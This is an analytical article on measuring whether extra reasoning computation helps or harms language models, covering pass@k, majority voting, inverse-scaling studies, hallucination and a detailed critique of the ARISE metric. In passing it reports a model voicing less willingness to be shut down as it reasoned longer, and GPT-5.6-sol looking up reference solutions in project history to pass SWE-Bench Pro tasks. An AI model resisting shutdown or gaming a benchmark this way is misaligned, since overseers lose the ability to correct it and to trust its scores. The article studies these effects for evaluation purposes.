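Ranking models may not require a large k. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the model's average success probability. For each problem, the method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success probability as equally likely. After c successes in N attempts, the estimate is (c + 1)/(N + 2). The method averages these estimates over the problems and calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. If two models' intervals overlap, the evaluator should not declare a winner. The method also handles graded answers, such as partly correct ones.

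With ten failures in ten attempts, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%, instead of zero. The prior pulls every estimate towards 50%, which can distort scores. If every problem had a true p of 5%, the average estimate after ten attempts would be 12.5%. The prior does not change the order of the models, because the same adjustment applies to all of them, and Hariri and colleagues prove that their ranking is always identical to the one from average accuracy. In the simple right-or-wrong case, the Bayesian method therefore adds only the interval.

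One study tested the stability of model rankings with 11 models and four sets of 30 competition problems, making 80 attempts at each problem. For each measure, it counted the attempts per problem needed for the ranking to match the one from all 80 attempts and stay the same. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, the ranking by average accuracy needed a mean of 44.2 attempts, and the ranking by the best version of pass@k needed 69.5. On problems from Brown University's 2025 olympiad, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On the 2025 AIME, even the ranking by average accuracy did not settle within 80 attempts, and with 20 models it did not settle on any of the four sets.

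This comparison favours average accuracy because the reference ranking is based on average accuracy. As the three-problem example shows, pass@k can rank models differently even without sampling error. A later study, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the hardest set, pass@2 reached only 0.937 even with all 80 attempts. A single attempt per problem was enough for a rough ranking, with the best methods reaching between 0.78 and 0.86 on the individual sets, which means they put about nine out of ten pairs of models in the right order.

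Ranking two models takes far more samples when their success rates are close. In a simulation from *Don't Pass@k*, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. With 80 attempts per problem, the better one came out ahead 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts per problem, or nearly 6,000 per model.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, show similar noise on larger benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A pass@1 score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of such runs in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs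 per task and detecting a 1-point improvement about 36.

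## Which measures can show that more computation made a model worse?

A measure can show that more computation made a model worse only if a problem counted as solved with less computation can count as unsolved with more. Pass@k and token curves that keep each run's best result can't show this, because they rise or stay level even if the model abandons a correct answer. Accuracy can fall as computation increases if it is measured at separate effort levels, by majority vote or on the last answer submitted.

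### Curves that cannot fall

Pass@k cannot fall as attempts are added, because a later failure does not cancel an earlier success. A curve over tokens behaves the same way under the definition that McFadyen and colleagues use at AISI. A run scores zero until it reaches its best result, and it keeps that result from then on. If run i has a best score of s_i and first reaches it after κ_i tokens, its score after t tokens is

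S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise

The published curve averages these scores over runs. Suppose a model working on the divisibility problem submits 301 after 60 tokens, corrects this to 400 after 600 tokens, then goes back to 301 after 900. Its score is 0 up to 600 tokens and 1 from then on, even though its final answer is wrong. The definition also hides early progress on tasks that give partial credit. A run whose three submissions score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 counts as 0 until the second submission and as 0.6 afterwards.

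Scoring a model by its best result suits a user who has a verifier to identify that result. Without one, the curve may count answers that the model produced and then dropped. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise separates a system's end-to-end performance from diagnostics of its pool of candidate answers.

Pass@k is guaranteed not to fall only when new attempts are added to the existing ones. If ten attempts share a fixed total budget, each must be shorter than a single attempt that uses the whole budget, and pass@10 can be lower than pass@1. McFadyen and colleagues saw this with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but on only 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Pass@k can also be lower at high effort than at low effort, because the two curves come from different runs.

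### Measures that can fall

| Measure | Can it fall with more computation? | What a fall means |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k, as attempts are added | No | |
| Best result so far in a run | No | |
| Accuracy at each effort level | Yes | The model lost more problems than it gained, perhaps by chance |
| Majority vote | Yes | Wrong answers won more of the votes |
| Last answer submitted | Yes | The model dropped correct answers more often than it found them |
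| pass^k, as attempts are added | Yes, and it cannot rise | Nothing by itself |

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one, as in pass@k. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, and gives an estimator analogous to the one for pass@k, C(c, k) / C(n, k) for c successes in n attempts. A model with two successes in five attempts has an estimated pass@2 of 70% and an estimated pass^2 of 10%. Raising k lowers pass^k and raises pass@k for any model that succeeds only some of the time, so an evaluator testing for harm should hold k fixed and compare pass^k at low and high effort.

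Accuracy at each effort level is the most direct test, but it shows only the net change. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Inkling four attempts at each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort. It solved 21 that it had failed at low effort, but failed all four attempts at five that it had previously solved.

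### How a majority vote gets worse

A majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, so extra votes do harm on problems where that answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that if the model sometimes answers such a problem correctly, the vote's chance of being right tends to zero as attempts are added, while coverage tends to 100%.

Suppose on each attempt at the divisibility problem, a model gives the right answer, 400, with probability 40% and gives 301 otherwise. With three attempts, the right answer wins the majority vote if it appears at least twice, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%. The last column of the table shows the vote on an easier problem, which the model gets right on 60% of attempts.

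| Attempts | Harder problem: at least one right | Harder problem: vote right | Easier problem: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 68% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% | 75% |
| 25 | practically 100% | 15% | 85% |

On a benchmark made up of these two problems, the vote would average 50% in every row. Extra votes would appear to do nothing, even though they help on one problem and do equal harm on the other. With a different mix, the average could rise and then fall, and Bay and Yearick cite earlier work that found this pattern.

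The right answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of attempts are right and six different wrong answers get 10% each, the vote converges on the right answer. Bay and Yearick found that this had a large effect in practice when they analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%.

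Voting improved accuracy on this benchmark as a whole. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while voting reached about 45% after 64 attempts and then changed little. Coverage kept rising, to 88%. Overall voting accuracy did not fall, so the harm that *When More Sampling Hurts* proves applies to individual problems, and gains on other problems can outweigh it.

### Scoring the first or last submission

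McFadyen and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on scoring each run by its best submission. They rescored the runs in which the model received no feedback on its answers, using either the first or the last submission. They consider this scoring arguably closer to real-world use.

Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models respond to medical conversations and are graded against criteria written by physicians. Models there reached a correct answer and then moved to a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, because models that found a correct solution kept it. This can be true only when the last submission is scored. Scoring the first submission must lower the solve rate, because their main results show success on SWE-Bench Pro rising by 12.7 points after the first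 submission in the same no-feedback condition.

The scoring may partly explain the HealthBench result. HealthBench gives partial credit. In their other analyses of repeated submissions, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if its best score was above the median, 0.38. A small change to an answer near such a threshold can turn a success into a failure. If the scoring is noisy, the best of several scores also tends to be higher than a typical one, although they found that unreliable scoring did not explain the gains from parallel attempts on this benchmark.

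On tasks marked only right or wrong, runs with feedback cannot show that more computation made a model worse, because they end at the first correct submission. An evaluator can detect such a loss on these tasks only by letting the model continue without feedback. On HealthBench, runs with feedback could still move from a good answer to a worse one, because only a perfect score would have ended a run as correct, and no submission got one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the problem is choosing the right answer after finding it. The paper's conclusions about serial and parallel scaling were the same under all three scoring rules.

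### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce negative scaling, which they call inverse scaling. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The simplest task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many there are. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or irrelevant pieces of Python code. In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from facts about the student's life, some of which have little to do with grades. The third consists of zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues which person has which property.

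Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning and compared average accuracy across them. In the natural setup, they asked for no particular amount, collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared the short ones with the long ones.

They called a trend inverse if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points, or if the error in predicted grades rose by more than 0.05 on a ten-point scale, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Changes of that size with overlapping intervals counted as noisy, and smaller ones as flat. Two points is a low bar, but many of the effects were much larger:

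| Task and setup | Model | Change with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant numbers, both setups | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% to 85–90% |
| Counting with irrelevant code, controlled | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% to about 80% |
| Counting with five irrelevant numerical statements, natural | DeepSeek R1 | 70% to 30% |
| Counting with irrelevant code, controlled | OpenAI o3 | Accuracy rose |

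The written reasoning suggests that the counting errors came from models trying to use everything in the prompt. They sometimes considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material. On the grades task, as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it the grades of 8 or 16 other students largely removed the problem. On the zebra puzzles, the results depended on the setup. Claude Opus 4's performance improved, declined and recovered as the requested amount of reasoning grew, but in the natural setup its longer answers were consistently worse.

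Longer reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to express willingness to be switched off, from 60% of its responses with little reasoning to 47% with a lot. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

These results show that negative scaling can happen, but give little evidence of how common it is. The same models kept their accuracy with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one that contains irrelevant information.

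A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* pointed out that confusion may make a model both reason for longer and answer wrongly, in which case the longer reasoning doesn't cause the error. This is a serious objection to the natural setup, because ranking five answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for a model getting stuck on one attempt. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, the largest in the table, appeared only in that setup. The objection is much weaker against the controlled setup, where the researchers chose the amount of reasoning and averaged over all the answers at each level. However, a request in that setup to think hard about a trivial question might itself suggest a trick.

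### Knowledge questions and hallucination

An accuracy score can also miss harm because it treats a wrong answer and a refusal to answer alike. For example, a model might be given 100 factual questions. At low effort it answers 40 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 40. At high effort it answers 42 correctly and 38 wrongly, and declines to answer 20. Its accuracy rises by two percentage points, but its wrong answers nearly double.

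In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found something close to this in several models. They tested 14 reasoning models, without access to outside sources, on three sets of factual questions and asked most of the models to answer only when sure. They reported accuracy and the hallucination ratio, the share of all questions a model answered wrongly.

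Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort and scored about the same. Gemini 2.5 improved, largely because its smallest budgets cut off its reasoning before it finished.

The hallucination ratio changed more. On SimpleQA, one of the three sets, it rose by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini as the model's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one example, it tentatively guessed a date, invented supporting details, and ended up fairly confident in a wrong answer.

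Two models, however, hallucinated less with more computation. Grok-3 mini's hallucination ratio fell by 2 to 8 points, depending on the question set, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 improved by over 12 points on SimpleQA. This was mostly because they declined to answer more often. Of the SimpleQA questions on which Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating, it declined to answer 93% and answered the rest correctly.

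Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, like an obscure person's birthday, from the question, so reasoning adds no information about it beyond what the model learned in training. The argument doesn't apply to questions that require combining several known facts. Consistent with this, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, the set with the most reasoning steps, but gained nothing more at high effort.

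### Evidence from 2026

Later studies have reproduced negative scaling, mostly on tasks with misleading or missing information. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) ranked answers by length, as Gema and colleagues did, but on other benchmarks. Longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two when the prompt contained no distracting material, but worse on every benchmark and for every model when it did. Because the study used the same ranking method, confusion could again explain part of the result.

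*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) avoids that difficulty because its researchers assigned the amount of reasoning. They used questions that do not contain enough information to settle the answer, so the correct response is to recognise this. Models did so 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% when told to reason the longest. Most of the drop came when models went from answering directly to reasoning at all. On comparison questions that did have an answer, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on average.

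Another approach is to interrupt a model as it reasons and check its answer at each point. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, compared answers across token budgets and tracked "flip events", in which the answer changes. They found that longer reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated accuracy step by step for six open-weight models. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy at the end of reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. This measure has the opposite bias to a curve that keeps the best result. Final accuracy can never exceed peak accuracy, so random variation alone will produce some apparent loss.

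Comparisons of effort levels on more recent models better reflect what a user would experience, and their results are mixed. Earlier, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons using Claude models and o4-mini. Sun and colleagues describe this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the leaderboard's wording also covers ties.

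Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts per problem, seven of the eight achieved or tied their own best score at the highest effort tested. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3% to 95.3%. Results were less consistent on Terminal-Bench, which gives agents 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-sol went from 76 tasks solved at high effort to 73 at the next level, and Kimi K3 went from 72 at high to 65 at maximum.

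Sun and colleagues emphasise that models often fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. But they ran each agent task only once per level, and some such reversals will happen by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at each level, it will succeed at the lower and fail at the higher 16% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol lost eight tasks and gained five in the step described above. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven among 13 changed results would occur 58% of the time. When Sun and colleagues ran a different software benchmark four times, reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. Their data therefore show that a model can fail at higher effort on a task it solved at lower effort, but not whether higher effort makes any task harder for the model.

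Their software engineering results suggest that improvements can be misleading too. On 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's pass rate rose from 61% at low effort to 77% at the highest level tested. But it also looked up the reference solution in the project's history on 16% of the tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest level. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59% at both levels. The sample is small, but much of the apparent benefit of reasoning may have come from looking up the answer more often.

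*CaveBench* (November 2026) tests reasoning about physical apparatus from images. When effort was raised from low to high on the same 200 questions, the model Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8%. Gemini's drop, from 31 correct answers to 16, is larger than chance would usually produce if the questions were independent. Sol improved from 40% to 100% on one type of apparatus but fell from 70% to 50% on another, though each of these types had only ten questions.

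*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, found that two of the newest models made large gains between low effort and the highest setting, with Opus 5.5 improving by 26.3 points and Astra 6.2 by 13.5. In 2026, more reasoning still makes some models worse on particular tasks, but it can help the strongest models a great deal. To find out which problems a model gets worse at, evaluators need to run each problem several times at each effort level, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

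## How does ARISE reward gains and penalise wasteful losses?

Yin and colleagues designed ARISE, which counts a lost problem for more than a newly solved one, to replace the slope metric.

### The slope metric

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) introduced the slope metric to compare ways of controlling how long a model reasons. The paper's own method, budget forcing, cuts off the model's reasoning at a token limit, or prolongs it by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, prolonging the reasoning raised the accuracy of the paper's model from 50% to 57%, after which accuracy levelled off.

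To calculate the slope metric, an evaluator takes every pair of points on the scaling curve, divides the change in accuracy by the change in tokens, and averages the results:

slope = average over all pairs a < b of (A(b) − A(a)) / (b − a)

A(b) is the model's accuracy when it uses b tokens. Suppose accuracy is 40% at 1,000 tokens, 50% at 2,000 and 60% at 4,000. The slopes between the three pairs of points are 10, 5 and 6.7 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, and the metric is their average, 7.2.

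Dividing the change in accuracy by the extra tokens used favours the model that used fewer tokens when two models gain the same accuracy, but it favours the one that used more when they lose the same accuracy. Suppose two models each drop from 70% to 60%, one after using 1,000 extra tokens and the other after using 4,000. Their slopes are −10 and −2.5 points per 1,000 tokens. Because a higher slope is supposed to be better, the second model ranks higher even though it wasted four times as many tokens on the same decline.

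This fault matters when someone uses the slope alone to rank models, but it hardly mattered for the metric's original purpose. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that the slope "must be positive for useful methods", so they did not need to rank negative slopes. They also reported the slope alongside the highest accuracy a method reached and how reliably it kept to its token limits.

The slope also depends only on overall accuracy. Out of 100 problems, a model that solves 15 new ones but fails 5 it used to solve has the same slope as a model that solves 10 new ones and loses none, if both use the same number of tokens.

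### The ARISE formula

ARISE deals with both faults by scoring each problem separately. Let a_j be the model's accuracy on a problem at effort level j, which is 0 or 1 for a single run, and let t_j be the tokens it used. The problem's score is

Σ_j (a_j − a_(j−1)) × w_j

where the weight w_j is t_(j−1)/t_j if accuracy rose and t_j/t_(j−1) if it fell. The model's ARISE score is the average over all problems.

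The table shows what one problem contributes when the model uses 1,000 tokens at low effort and 4,000 at high effort.

| Low effort | High effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +0.25 |
| Right | Wrong | −4 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

This ranks the two declining models correctly. If both start at 1,000 tokens per problem and lose 10 problems out of 100 without gaining any, the model that goes up to 2,000 tokens scores −0.2, and the one that goes up to 5,000 scores −0.5.

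Yin and colleagues use ratios in the weights because the same number of extra tokens is a larger proportional increase on an easy problem than on a hard one. Another 1,000 tokens doubles the computation on a problem that took 1,000, but adds only 10% on a problem that took 10,000. They make losses count for more than gains because a model that uses more computation to get a worse result has wasted it, and its penalty should grow with the amount wasted.

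The second argument supports some extra penalty, but not this particular size. If the token count rises by a factor of r, each gain adds 1/r to the score and each loss subtracts r, so it takes r² gains to make up for one loss. If the token count quadruples, it takes 16. A model that gained 15 problems out of 100 and lost one would then score slightly below zero, although its accuracy had risen by 14 points. Few users would value answers this way. A user who values a correct answer far more than the tokens should care roughly equally about losing one and gaining one.

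### Adjacent levels and bounds

With more than two effort levels, ARISE compares each level only with the one before it. Suppose a model gets one problem wrong at 1,000 tokens, right at 2,000, wrong at 4,000 and right at 8,000. The problem scores 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1. If the formula compared every pair of levels, as the slope metric does, it would add another 0.125 for going from wrong at the first level to right at the last. Yin and colleagues object that this extra reward would ignore the loss in between and could even exceed the penalty for it. In fact it cannot exceed the penalty, because the reward is always below 1 and the penalty always above 1. But comparing adjacent levels is still simpler, because it counts each change once.

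An ARISE score can lie anywhere between minus infinity and 1. On any problem, gains and losses alternate, so gains outnumber losses by at most one. Each gain adds less than 1 and each loss subtracts more than 1, so the total stays below 1. There is no lower limit because the penalty for a loss grows the longer the model reasoned before getting the problem wrong.

A single problem can greatly lower a model's overall score, although Yin and colleagues expect scores below −1 to be rare in practice. Their experiments allowed up to 32,768 reasoning tokens. A model that solved a problem in 500 tokens and then failed it after using the full allowance would lose about 66 points on that problem. On a benchmark of 60 problems, this would lower the overall score by 1.1, more than twice the best score any model achieved on any of their mathematics and science sets.

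The upper limit holds only if the model uses more tokens on every problem at every higher effort level. Yin and colleagues say this is true "by construction", but an effort setting does not fix the number of tokens. A model that used 4,000 tokens and failed at low effort, then solved the problem with 1,000 at high effort, would score 4.

### Adaptive sampling

A reasoning model's answers and token counts vary from run to run, so Yin and colleagues run each problem several times at each level and put the averages into the formula. If a problem's average accuracy rises from 30% to 70% while its average token use quadruples, its score is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

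ARISE adjusts the number of runs to how much the results vary. After three runs, it divides the standard deviation of the accuracy by its mean, does the same for the token counts, and adds the two numbers. It then adds runs until the sum is below 0.5 or the total reaches ten. In tests with GPT-5 on AIME problems, a threshold stricter than 0.5 required many more runs and made the score only slightly more stable. Going beyond ten runs also brought little benefit.

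Adaptive sampling reduces variation. Over five repetitions of the whole evaluation, the standard deviation of ARISE on code and agent tasks averaged 14% of its mean, compared with 28% for the slope metric. On tasks with images, the figures were 8% and 15%. Yin and colleagues credit the sampling for this, and their other results support that explanation. With a single run per problem, ARISE varied about as much as the slope metric or more, particularly on GPQA Diamond. Adaptive sampling then cut ARISE's variance by 76% and the slope metric's by 54%. ARISE's greater stability therefore comes mostly from how they collected the data, and evaluators could use the same method for other metrics.

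The ARISE paper also compared adaptive sampling with giving every problem the same number of runs. Both methods averaged five runs per problem and level. Equal allocation reduced the variance by 31% relative to a single run, and adaptive allocation reduced it by 58%. Averaging five independent runs would normally cut the variance of average accuracy by 80%, so 31% is a surprisingly weak baseline.

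### Results for 22 models

Yin and colleagues tested 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek on 11 sets of problems covering mathematics, science, programming, agent tasks and images. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the rankings are of little use for choosing a model now. The table shows some of the results on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Levels compared | ARISE | Slope, in points per 1,000 tokens |
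|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking off, on | 0.45 | 14.6 |
| o3 | Low, medium, high | 0.30 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Thinking off, on | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | Low, medium, high | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low, medium, high | −0.33 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Low, medium, high | −0.40 | 2.1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was best on both measures. The results differ most for gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models, whose slopes are about the same as GPT-5's but whose ARISE scores are far below zero. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the problems the models lost as effort rose. Between medium and high effort, gpt-oss-20B lost 10% of the AIME problems. The larger gpt-oss-120B lost 6.7% between low and medium effort and another 6.7% between medium and high, while GPT-5 lost none.

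On a set of 60 problems, 10% is only six and 6.7% is only four. If those six were gpt-oss-20B's only losses, it must have used at least four times as many tokens on them at high effort as at medium effort to end up at −0.40.

The model's overall accuracy, meanwhile, improved enormously. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the following results for gpt-oss-20B without tools:

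| Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.1% | 80.0% | 92.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |

Raising the effort from low to high on AIME problems would more than double the number a user gets right, so the score of −0.40 does not mean that the user should have stayed at low effort.

Some of the losses may not be failures of reasoning. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B uses over 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average, so some runs could well have reached the limit of 32,768 that Yin and colleagues set. A model that is cut off before it can answer is wrong at the greatest possible length, which ARISE penalises most. A higher limit might have turned some of these losses into correct answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* argues for treating the prompt, the stopping rule and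 the budget as part of the system under evaluation, and an ARISE score likewise applies to a model and its token limit together.

The slope metric can be negative, although Yin and colleagues also seem to imply otherwise when they write that it gave only positive values "regardless of degradation". It was positive here because overall accuracy rose for all 22 models on all eight text-based sets. These results therefore contain no example of the fault with which they introduce ARISE, that the slope metric puts models whose accuracy falls in the wrong order. In practice, the two measures differ because of how ARISE weights gains and losses on individual problems.

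They also cite rising scores from one model to the next as support. The average rose from 0.13 for o1 to 0.24 for o3. Among Claude models, it was 0.08 for Sonnet 4, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.47 for Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out in the same month, so the difference between them isn't evidence of progress over time. They also report that larger Qwen3 models generally score higher on code and agent tasks, though with many exceptions. For example, on τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated customers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.29 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.24.

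### Why random variation lowers the score

Since ARISE punishes losses more than it rewards gains, it penalises models for luck. This follows from the formula. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at both effort levels and uses four times as many tokens at the higher one. With one run per level, it appears to gain the problem a quarter of the time and to lose it a quarter of the time. The expected score is

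0.25 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.94

even though the extra computation made no difference to its accuracy. The slope metric doesn't have this bias, because chance gains and losses cancel out in an average accuracy.

Averaging over more runs reduces the bias, but slowly. The table gives expected scores for a benchmark made up entirely of such problems and for one on which the model really improves, from 50% to 70%. In both cases, the number of tokens increases fourfold and the number of runs is fixed in advance.

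| Runs per level | Score with no real change | Score with a real gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.94 | −0.51 |
| 3 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| 10 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0 | +0.05 |

Even with ten runs, the most that Yin and colleagues used, the improving model's expected score is just below zero. The bias will usually be smaller on real benchmarks than in the table, because they contain many problems that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and chance hardly affects those. But a model that solves many problems only some of the time will score worse than a consistent one, whether or not extra computation helps it. A negative ARISE score is therefore weak evidence of negative scaling unless the evaluator also calculates the score that chance alone would produce.

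OpenAI's accuracy figures for gpt-oss-20B allow a rough estimate of how many losses would occur by chance. The model solves about 76% of AIME problems at medium effort and 92% at high effort. If its failures at high effort were spread randomly across problems, a single run at each level would show about 6% of problems solved at medium effort but failed at high effort. Yin and colleagues counted 10%, or six problems. Failures tend to fall on the harder problems, so chance probably accounts for less than 6%, and averaging over several runs should lower it further. Some of the losses may well be real, but six problems are too few to be sure how many.

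### When three failures end the sampling

The adaptive rule is meant to deal with this kind of noise, but it stops too early on some problems that need more runs. If a model fails a problem three times in a row, its measured accuracy is zero with no variation. Sampling then stops if the token counts are also reasonably steady, and the formula treats the problem as one the model cannot solve.

A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem fails its first three runs 42% of the time, which ends the sampling. Three initial successes also end it, but they are rare for this model. If token counts are as steady as GPT-5's typically were, any mixture of successes and failures leads to the full ten runs. The recorded accuracy would then average 18% instead of 25%, while a problem with a true accuracy of 75% would average 82%. The stopping rule therefore exaggerates the difference between hard and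 easy problems.

It also treats rare successes and rare failures very differently, because it divides by the average accuracy. One success in ten runs gives a value of 3 for the accuracy part of the measure, while one failure in ten gives 0.33, although the standard deviation is the same. This difference has no basis in the ARISE formula, where wrongly recording an accuracy of 10% distorts the score as much as wrongly recording one of 90%.

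By contrast, under the adaptive method of Kazdan and colleagues, three failures are a reason to continue sampling. Their aim is to predict pass@k at large k, but the difference between a hard problem and an impossible one also matters for ARISE. If a problem's true pass rate is 25% at two successive levels but it is recorded at 0% and then 30%, ARISE counts a gain, or a loss if the order is reversed.

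### The choice of effort levels

The number of effort levels changes the score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model fails a problem with 1,000 tokens and solves it with 4,000. With only these two levels, the score is 0.25. If the evaluator adds a level at 2,000 tokens, the score becomes 0.5, whether the model first solves the problem at 2,000 or at 4,000. If the model instead solves the problem with 1,000 tokens and fails it with 4,000, the penalty is 4 with two levels and 2 with three.

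With many closely spaced levels, each weight approaches 1, and a problem whose result changes only once scores close to +1 or −1. The token penalty almost disappears. An evaluator could therefore make a model look better at using extra computation by testing it at more levels.

This affects the published comparison, because OpenAI's models had three levels and most of the others had two, with thinking off and on. The extra level favours OpenAI's models when gains are clean, but it may also hurt them, because each additional step can add chance losses. Turning thinking on is also a different kind of change from raising effort from low to medium, and the increase in tokens depends on the settings the developer offers. Scores are easier to compare if every model has the same number of levels at roughly the same token ratios, though developers' settings may not allow it.

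A developer could also raise a model's score by making its lowest effort level worse. That level is only ever the starting point of a comparison, so using more tokens there increases the credit for later gains and reduces the penalty for later losses. Suppose the model pads its short answers from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 without changing their content, and still uses 4,000 at high effort. The credit for each gain rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the penalty for each loss falls from 4 to 2. The metric is meant to discourage waste, but here it rewards waste at the lowest level. Making the model less accurate at low effort would also raise the score, since it would leave more wrong answers to correct at higher effort.

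### Strong models and unchanged problems

ARISE measures how much a model improves from its own starting point, so a model that is right at every level scores 0, the same as a model that is always wrong. A model that already solves 90% of the problems at its lowest level can score at most 0.1, provided its token use rises on every problem. Improvement is reasonable to measure, but it is a poor guide to which model to use. A model's score can also fall over successive versions just because its quick answers have become better.

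ARISE penalises losses in proportion to the tokens wasted, but it does not penalise waste on problems whose result stays the same. QwQ-32B-Preview, which worked out 2 + 3 thirteen times, would lose no points for it if its shorter answer was also correct. A model that thought a hundred times longer about a problem it could not solve would lose none either. In many evaluations these unchanged problems will account for most of the tokens, so ARISE misses most of the usage that a user would want to reduce.

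### Whether the published scores fit the formula

Readers can check an ARISE score against the model's overall change in accuracy. If token use rises on every problem, ARISE counts a gain as less than the rise in accuracy and a loss as more than the fall, so the score cannot exceed the model's accuracy at the highest level minus its accuracy at the lowest.

The score for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fails this check. On AIME, Yin and colleagues gave it 0.29, almost twice GPT-5's score. The ceiling on strong models might explain GPT-5's low score, but it cannot explain the smaller model's 0.29, which would require an improvement of at least 29 percentage points. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that, with thinking on, the model solved only 10.7% of the 2024 problems and 15.1% of the 2025 problems. The average is 12.9%, so its ARISE score should have been no higher than 0.13.

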